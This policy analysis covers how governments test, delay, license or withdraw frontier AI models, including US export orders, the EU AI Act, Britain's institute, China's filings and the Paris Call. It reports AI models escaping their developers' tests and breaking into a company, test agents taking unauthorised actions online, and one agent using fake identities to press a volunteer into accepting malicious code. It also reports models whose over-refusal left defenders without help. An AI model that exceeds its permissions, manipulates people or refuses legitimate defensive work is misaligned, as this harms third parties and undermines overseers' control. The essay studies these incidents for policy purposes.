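A licensing requirement stops a dangerous model before anyone can use it. Disclosure cannot do this, and an audit does so only if someone acts on the result. Licensing also delays every safe model until officials finish reviewing it. Commenting on one blueprint for federal assessments before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

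American developers released about two leading models a month in spring 2026. At that pace, the government would have about two models under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 90. An agency without enough staff for that would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

Private verifiers could add capacity. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports them, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt faster than fixed rules. That market barely exists yet. The Institute suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

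Licensing could also entrench the advantage that large firms already have under informal review, though the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds reduce this problem by sparing small developers most of the work. Large firms can also influence the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. The draft is evidence that companies try to shape regulation, but it counts against the theory that the biggest ones always want licensing to shut out their rivals, since a weak law that ruled out a stronger one could serve them better.

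The remaining objection concerns free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before publication. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

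The free-speech objection is strongest against a licence to publish open weights, because publishing weights, like publishing source code, lets other people run and study a program. But nobody can read billions of weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code, so a court might treat weights more like a machine. Selling hosted access is even harder to describe as publication. Developers might argue that the model's answers are speech and that users have a right to receive them, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

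Disclosure laws can also be challenged under the First Amendment, because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. SB 53 is probably less vulnerable to such a challenge, because it mostly concerns a product's physical dangers and the company's own tests.

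The Supreme Court did not forbid all licensing of films, even though films are plainly speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and it required a prompt ruling from a judge. A model-licensing law with similar limits would have a better chance in court than an order with no end date and no hearing.

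## How other governments respond

The bills in Congress would set American developers' obligations to the US government, but most other countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Their hospitals, banks and security teams rent models from American companies or download Chinese ones, so another government can create a security problem for them just by cutting off the supply.

The harm from losing access to a model depends on how much of the work it does. A doctor who uses one to summarise patient notes can go back to writing the summaries. A bank that has automated its fraud checks would have to retest the whole process before switching to another model, because two models respond differently to the same instructions. Cyber defenders have the least time to adapt, since attackers may be using a model that still works.

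### The June shutdown seen from abroad

The US order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, probably did less damage in Britain than The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* suggests. The article reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost tools they had built into their work. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, said only that hospitals were "piloting" it. Anthropic also kept its other models running. The same order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would have done much more harm, and Anthropic, with about 90 minutes to comply, could have given them almost no warning.

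The EU's cyber defenders got access to Anthropic's Mythos models late. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had given its approved partners a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

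European officials objected cautiously to US export controls on Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then held talks with the White House. According to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026), the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch Fable 5 off, rather than with the company that made it.

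Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Publicly, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed dependence rather than the Americans. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, who ran two central banks before he entered politics, saw a weakness in relying on a few powerful models similar to the one in that crisis.

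Allied pressure had little visible effect. Chatham House mentions that a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models was discussed at that week's G7 summit, but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Access returned only after Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a settlement.

### Building or downloading an alternative

Many politicians concluded that their countries needed models of their own. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls for greater digital autonomy, and its accompanying note cites Adobe's suspension of services in Venezuela in 2019 after an earlier Trump order. The British government told the House of Lords it was spending £1.6 billion on domestic AI, most of it on hardware. The government wants Britain to make something other countries can't do without, which would give the country bargaining power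 even if it never built a leading model.

An adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said in the same debate that the institute could train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That might buy a model useful for public services, but not a leading one. Unless Britain also made its own chips, the model would probably run on American ones, whose export the US government already controls. A national model would be more likely to protect hospitals from suddenly losing access to AI than to give cyber defenders the best hacking tools.

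Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper, and no government can switch off a copy that runs on a hospital's own computers. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. The Turing adviser warned against relying on Chinese models too. A country that uses one still depends on the Chinese developer for the next version, and must itself check the model for hidden faults or political bias.

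### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates frontier models through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. By the estimates given earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is at about a third of it.

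The presumption is only a starting point. A developer can argue that its model does not deserve the label, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply it to a smaller model because of the model's abilities or number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
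- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The developer does not need permission to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets out the developer's duties and names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

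The US government treats the first two as national security matters. The EU can't, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can't use it to regulate a system that France buys only for its army. But the Act still covers a commercial model that could help a terrorist, and the Commission regulates it as a dangerous product on the European market. It does so under published rules, which RUSI contrasts with the classified threshold in Trump's executive order.

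The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation.

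None of these powers would have helped in June, because the Commission can't make a company keep a model on the European market against American orders. It can take a model off the market, but that would deprive European hospitals and defenders of it, much as the American order did, so the Commission has good reason to prefer fines or required repairs.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

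The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped during the companies' own tests. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for details of that summer's escapes, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The cases could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

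The companies can plausibly argue that the AI Act does not cover the breakouts, because they happened during tests and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

According to Bloomberg's sources, a breakout could show that a company had failed to assess risks properly during its internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this view, since under them a model's life begins with its main training run and developers should manage systemic risk from then on. The exemption also gives less protection if the escaped model was already on sale, because it covers only what happens before a model reaches the market.

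A third, weaker argument is that a model breaking into a real company counts as "testing in real-world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental break-in.

The Commission's strongest case is therefore probably about how the companies managed the risks of models they sold or went on to sell. If the companies win, the EU may be unable to use the Act to punish a careless test of an unreleased model, even if the test damages a European business, though it will still be able to punish a careless release. Ordinary computer-crime and liability laws would still apply.

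### Britain's institute

AISI tests models with their developers' agreement. It can tell a company what it has found, publish the results and advise the government, but it can't stop a release. The minister told the Lords that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch, and that the government had used the findings to advise companies and regulators on their defences.

A peer objected that Anthropic had released the models even though AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account and replied that each sector's regulators were best placed to manage AI risks. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use a model, but its instructions do not restrict a criminal using the same model at home.

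Testing by agreement also gives Britain no remedy when a company declines. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called this "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Mythos 5.1 release looks like an exception so far, since OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before release that same month, and AISI has since reported results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

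In October the British government proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of legal powers over access to models among ten gaps in British policy. It also lists the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI and the need for stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

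Legal powers might make developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas AISI has often received models early partly because it isn't one. But voluntary cooperation is of little use if a company can withdraw it just when a model is most dangerous. Parliament could let a separate regulator compel tests while AISI keeps doing the technical work.

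### China's rules for public services

China requires more before launch than any of these governments, but only for services offered to its own public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this filing works like a licence. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials tested models directly with batches of questions, and that one company failed without a clear explanation and spent months adjusting its model. By the end of that year, 302 services had completed the process.

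China's measures mainly target political content. They forbid a service to generate material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorist, violent and obscene material. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, which also include discrimination and violations of privacy. Under the guidance, companies test a model with one set of questions it should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

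The same guidance asks companies to pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves. Chinese officials developed these themes further in a governance framework in 2024 and 2025, but that framework is voluntary. The binding rules are much more precise about chatbot content than about help with hacking.

The scope of China's Interim Measures helps explain why a government that controls speech so tightly lets its companies release their models' weights. The measures do not cover companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and a developer that posts weights on a foreign website is not running a chatbot for Chinese users. DeepSeek's app filters sensitive answers, but an American company can run the weights without that filter. In February 2025, the US company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's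 R1 to answer questions that the original refused. Beijing loses little from these releases because the Chinese public still uses the approved services, while Chinese companies gain users and influence abroad.

China can also restrict exports. In 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations and some language-related AI to a list of exports that need a licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It did not design those entries to cover the weights of large language models. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, complied with export law. China has reportedly considered keeping its best new models at home, and it could adapt its export controls to do so.

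### What each government can do to a model

The table compares the four systems as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out general powers, such as criminal law, that any government might use.

| | Test it | Delay its release | Withdraw it | Choose its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By agreement | By informal request, as with GPT-5.6 | Used an export-control order once; no court has ruled on it | Has approved lists of early users |
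| European Union | Can demand access and fine a refusal | No approval needed | Yes, from the European market | No |
| Britain | By agreement; a bill would add powers | No | No | No |
| China | Required for public services | Yes, until the service completes its filing | Can suspend a service or block a foreign one | No tiers for users; can license technology exports |

The United States has the weakest law for controlling model releases but the widest reach, because the companies that hold the weights are American and its government can affect their users in every country. The EU has clearer powers, with published limits and a right to go to court, but they apply only within its borders. Britain learns a great deal about models it can't control. China can keep a chatbot from its own public for months while letting the same company publish the weights for users elsewhere.

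None of the four can recall an open-weight model, whatever the table's third column allows for a hosted one.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on some common rules. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and leaves the text open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but does not include Japan's Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

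The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would help countries without a testing institute. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment responds to the summer's breakouts more directly than a rule about release would. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models but agree to no limit on publishing the weights.

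Many of the promises in the Paris Call are loose enough for signatories to back out. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

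The text also contains no promise to keep a model available in an allied country, to warn users before a shutdown, or to give allied institutes a model before release. Even if the United States had signed the text, the order of 12 June would not have violated its terms.

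## The arguments for treating access to models as a security matter

American officials of both parties give four main reasons for restricting access to frontier models. They argue that the models give attackers abilities they lack, that defenders need time to prepare, that rival states would benefit from access, and that private companies should not decide who gets access alone. Each reason has some force, but its premises hold better for some models and restrictions than for others.

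Calling something a security matter also changes who decides. RUSI calls this "securitisation", a term from security studies for presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures and a smaller group of decision-makers. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some of this attention, but worries that people outside that group then lose their say over who may use the models and on what terms.

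### Giving many people abilities that few had

In spring 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the "ultimate threat" from AI as somebody stumbling on something "10 times worse than Covid", Transformer reported. Five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote in a letter of 3 August that frontier models "may also lower barriers for malicious cyber activity" (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the cyber risk had already arrived and that future models might be very good at biological or nuclear threats.

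The argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm but lack the ability.
2. A model would supply what they lack.
3. They could not easily get it elsewhere.
4. Restricting the model would stop more harm than it causes.

The second premise depends on what is holding attackers back. A simple multiplication shows why this matters:

capable attackers = people who want to attack × share with the skill × share who can get the materials

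Suppose 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, 1 percent have the skill, and 10 percent can get the materials without detection. That leaves one capable attacker. If a model raises the skilled share to 5 percent, there are five. If DNA suppliers then screen orders more carefully, so that only 2 percent can get the materials undetected, the number falls back to one. These figures are illustrative, and the shares are actually linked, since a trained biologist can order supplies more easily than someone without training. But they show that a government worried about biological attacks can act on materials as well as on models.

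The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group that had intent, money and trained scientists but still failed to make a working biological weapon. In the early 1990s it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo and hurt nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas. A knowledgeable AI assistant might have caught the mistake about the strain, but it could have done less about the cult's sprayers, which clogged. The large laboratory experiment of 2025 suggests the same limit, since models gave novices at most modest help with hands-on work.

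Hacking is different at every step. The materials are a computer and an internet connection, which almost anyone can get. Many more people want to do it, because it pays. An attacker who fails loses little and can move on to another target in minutes. The model can also do the work itself. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used false identities it had created to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Someone with very little skill could use an agent that can attempt this unaided.

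The argument about novices leaves out skilled attackers, who also benefit from models. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its own software around a commercially available model and used it to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group already knew how to hack, but the model saved it labour. Such groups are also the best able to adapt an open-weight model when a company closes their accounts, so restricting hosted models probably does more to stop novices than professionals.

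The third premise is a claim about marginal risk, so officials have to check it for each model. Critics attacked the June order against Anthropic on this point. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

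The evidence of uplift is therefore stronger for hacking, but the case for filters may be stronger for biology. Most hacking victims can eventually recover, while an epidemic could kill people in every country before anyone had a vaccine. Filtering detailed help with pathogens also inconveniences only a few researchers, whereas filtering help with hacking hinders the people who fix software. The size of the possible harm can justify caution about biology even while the evidence of uplift is thin. Executive Order 14409 has the opposite emphasis. It leaves out biology, which Bessent, whose department helps run the order's framework, considered the worst danger.

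### Giving defenders a head start

Kratsios described Mythos Preview as a chance to "build the strongest cyber fortress in the world" by finding and fixing flaws before adversaries could use them. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that governments were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (CyberScoop, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access (quoted in Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

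The argument holds only if defenders use the time to fix what they find and attackers do not get the same ability elsewhere in the meantime. For example, suppose selected defenders get a model on day 0 and immediately find a set of flaws. The public gets the model on day 30, but a hospital needs until day 90 to receive and install all the repairs. Attackers can then use the model against the hospital for 60 days.

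If a comparable open-weight model appears before the public release, the exposure starts on that day instead:

days of exposure = day the operator finishes patching − day attackers first get the ability

The result is zero if the operator finishes first. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Public release | Comparable open-weight model | Patching finished | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
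| No delay | Day 0 | After day 90 | Day 90 | 90 |
| 30-day delay | Day 30 | After day 90 | Day 90 | 60 |
| 90-day delay | Day 90 | After day 90 | Day 90 | 0 |
| 90-day delay, early open model | Day 90 | Day 45 | Day 90 | 45 |
| 180-day delay, early open model | Day 180 | Day 45 | Day 90 | 45 |
| 30-day delay, faster patching | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 50 | 20 |

Extending the delay from 30 to 90 days removes the exposure if no open-weight model appears. If one appears on day 45, any further delay doesn't protect against attackers who can download it, and it keeps the closed model from defenders outside the selected group. Faster patching helps in either case, because each day sooner that the hospital finishes shortens its exposure by a day.

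This calculation could overstate or understate the imaginary hospital's exposure. Attackers need time to find a flaw after they get a model, so the exposure may be shorter. But a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so some can start before they have the model. The open-weight model might also arrive later than day 45. About five months passed between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which would have been long enough for the hospital. But a company that reaches the same ability three months after the leader has only about two of those months left, so delaying its model gains less time.

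Operators often take far longer than they should to install repairs. Microsoft published a repair for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry ransomware spread through that flaw 59 days later, on 12 May, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Those hospitals had not installed the repair, so finding the flaw sooner would not have helped them. The Brennan Center makes the same point about the order's 30-day limit, which has to cover testing, any dispute about the results and the start of repairs.

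Averages can hide this problem. If 90 percent of hospitals patch within a month and the rest never do, a two-month delay fully protects the first group but only postpones the risk for the second. Axios reported that Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told a conference that the change would hit under-resourced sectors hardest and that they would need federal help. Cairncross said that AI had "dragged to the surface" problems that organisations had neglected for decades. A delay won't fix those problems unless someone also pays for the work.

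Some security experts would give the models to far more defenders. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, accepts that some malicious users would get access too, but thinks the risk is worth taking because defenders everywhere could start work at once. He compares it to open-source software and public rewards for finding bugs, which strengthen security even though they reveal weaknesses. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, gave a reason for caution at the same event as Haugh. He expected a near-term period in which "offense is uniquely advantaged". An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to repair many and wait for customers to install the updates.

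These views are more compatible than they first appear. If attackers gain more at first, a short delay makes sense, provided that many more defenders quickly get access during it. A long delay with access limited to a small group has the disadvantages of both approaches. In May, David Sacks predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and said the answer was to harden American systems. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China less than a year from having such models, if it did not have them already.

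Defenders can even lose their head start and fall behind. According to the senators, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model that anyone could download, because the best American models refused too many of its requests. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, and no government order required them.

### Keeping models from rival states

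Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason for the June order. When he lifted it, he referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models still presented, according to Fox Business. The Democratic senators also listed foreign intelligence operations among the dangers of frontier models. Bessent said more broadly that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

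The security argument justifies a restriction only if a rival would gain something important from the American model that it could not get from its own, and the restriction would limit the rival's access. The restriction must also benefit the United States more than it harms it.

A rival's gains depend on how it gets the model. An army would be reckless to plan its logistics on a hosted American service, because it would be sending its plans to a company that answers to the US government. It could safely use stolen or published weights on its own computers. Researchers linked to China's army have already taken this route, describing in 2024 a military chatbot built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Hosted access is more useful for hacking, where the attacker reveals less of value, and for distillation, where the rival wants the model's answers themselves. The security argument therefore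 strongly supports guarding weights and detecting false accounts, but gives much weaker support to shutting out every foreign customer.

Closing accounts also means losing intelligence about the people who used them. Anthropic could describe the Chinese operation against 30 targets because it ran the model and could see the requests. If the group had used downloaded weights, no American company would have seen its requests.

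The main counterargument, which the administration also makes, is that wide use of American models itself improves national security. Kratsios said the way to win was "adoption, adoption, adoption", and that he wanted developing countries to be "reliant on the American tech stack". The 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced by AGORA, says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards. On 4 August 2026, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth". Nextgov noted that on the same day the White House told developers it would exclude open-weight models from its testing programme.

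Wide adoption of American models could help the United States. Sales pay for the next generation of models. Allies that use good tools are also harder to hack. This matters directly to the United States in places such as Japan, where American bases depend on local power and water, as Ferren points out. Customers who use American models also avoid Chinese ones, which the senators think could expose them to censorship and espionage.

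However, reliance gives Washington leverage only if it might cut customers off, and customers who expect that will try to avoid relying on it. The June order demonstrated this leverage but also reduced its future value. The senators note that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory on a US export blacklist roughly doubled after the order. That is weak evidence that customers switched, since investors may have been reacting to other news or guessing. Allied governments' plans to build or download alternatives are better evidence, although most predate June and few would replace a frontier model soon.

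Officials can pursue both aims if they keep restrictions narrow. They can protect the weights, act against distillers, and bar particular military and intelligence bodies while promising everyone else stable access. But they cannot easily promote American models as dependable while keeping the power to withdraw them from all foreigners on 90 minutes' notice. The openness policy has its own contradiction, because a rival's army can download an American open-weight model as freely as an ally's hospital can. The administration could argue that Chinese models of similar quality are already available, but that defence applies only to American models that are no better than the Chinese ones.

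### Who should decide

Before Treasury Secretary Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April 2026, a source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he understood that Anthropic was a private company "but there is a role for government", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). This was a change for the administration, whose action plan had said less than a year earlier that the decision to release an open or closed model was "fundamentally up to the developer". Schiff (2026), a Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

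The argument for public authority starts from the fact that people outside the company bear much of the risk. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, though they never agreed to the company's terms and may never have heard of the model. The company has a commercial reason to release early, and nobody elected its executives. Some AI executives accept this argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before he received the Commerce Department's letter.

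These are good reasons to take the final decision away from companies, but weaker reasons to give it to a few officials in the executive branch. Government has a better claim than a company to make that decision only if it knows enough to judge the models, answers to the public, and uses the power for the stated purpose.

The government's knowledge is uneven. The NSA understands hacking better than any company, but Lawfare notes that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review a model, because the dangers also include biological and chemical ones. Voters can hardly hold the government accountable for a decision when they don't know what the test was or how the model did. AsiaOne quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint about the limited release of GPT-5.6: "No law. No process. No oversight."

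The government also has its own interests. It is a large customer for the same models, and this reportedly influenced its request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos Preview. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. It found the Windows flaw behind WannaCry and reportedly exploited it for more than five years, warning Microsoft only after somebody stole its attack tool. An agency that receives a model first could find thousands of flaws, and it would be tempted to keep some secret. The clearinghouse for reporting flaws reduces that danger only if the NSA passes on what it finds.

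Discretion also makes it easier for officials to abuse their powers for reasons unrelated to security. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the administration needs only a legal tool, such as an export control or a supply-chain designation, to retaliate against a company it dislikes. One federal judge has found retaliation in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, though no court has found it in the export order. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, warned the president's supporters that a Democratic administration could inherit the same powers.

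Government review of models could also affect speech, because people use models to write, research and argue. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warns that a release condition about cyber weapons could grow into a demand that a company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China's filing system, which began as a light registration requirement and grew into political vetting. China is an imperfect guide, since its government censored the internet long before chatbots, and an American developer could challenge such a demand in court. But President Trump has already shown an interest in models' output, ordering agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". A government may choose what it buys, but companies would find officials' preferences much harder to ignore if the same officials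 could also delay a release.

Cairncross defends flexibility by saying that a conventional regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. This is a fair objection to writing a test score into law, but not to setting a fixed procedure. The senators asked the administration for procedural rules, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to use.

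### Weapons, medicines and encryption

Officials often explain their policies by comparing models to things that governments already control. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", and Sacks thought there was "some truth" in this. The comparison is accurate in that a model can carry out an attack as well as describe one. But software makers need much the same ability to protect their customers, while civilians don't need missiles to protect themselves from missiles. Most people also use the same model for ordinary work. And if Fable 5 had really been a weapon, nationality would have been a strange test for access, since American criminals would have passed it.

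Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should go to the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The comparison is appealing because drug companies have to produce evidence before they can sell a drug. But a drug trial tests one substance for one use in a defined group of patients, while a model has countless uses, its developer keeps changing it, and customers connect it to tools that the testers never saw. The main danger also comes from people who deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards, which drug trials don't have to account for.

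Critics of drug-style approval emphasise the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that American regulators approved the first widely used beta blocker, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It also says that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. The warning is sound, but the drug timelines overstate the likely delay for AI models, since the longest government review in the drafts of Trump's order was 90 days.

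The present system also lacks the protections that drug regulation gives applicants. Görgen notes that the FDA is a civilian regulator whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court, while the intelligence agencies that test models work in secret. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but considers the current arrangement worse in some respects because companies get neither published reasons nor a proper appeal.

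Encryption software is the closest precedent for controlling the export of a general-purpose digital tool. Until the end of 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, because its intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Companies could generally export only products with short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by the weaker version in eight days. Strong encryption spread despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for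 about three years without bringing charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but some web software kept its weak export settings. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use them.

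The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which was much of what the intelligence agencies wanted. But foreign competitors supplied it instead, and the weakened products left American internet users less safe long after the policy had ended. Both outcomes are relevant to models that a government restricts or a company weakens under pressure.

The comparison with encryption fails in two ways that favour the government. Encryption mainly protects its users, so spreading it made most people safer, while a frontier model can help an attacker as readily as a defender. A capable programmer could also write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a description alone, because training one takes a vast number of chips. The developer can keep the weights private and switch off a user's account, so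 export controls on a hosted model can work where controls on PGP could not. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, because copies can then spread as easily as PGP did.
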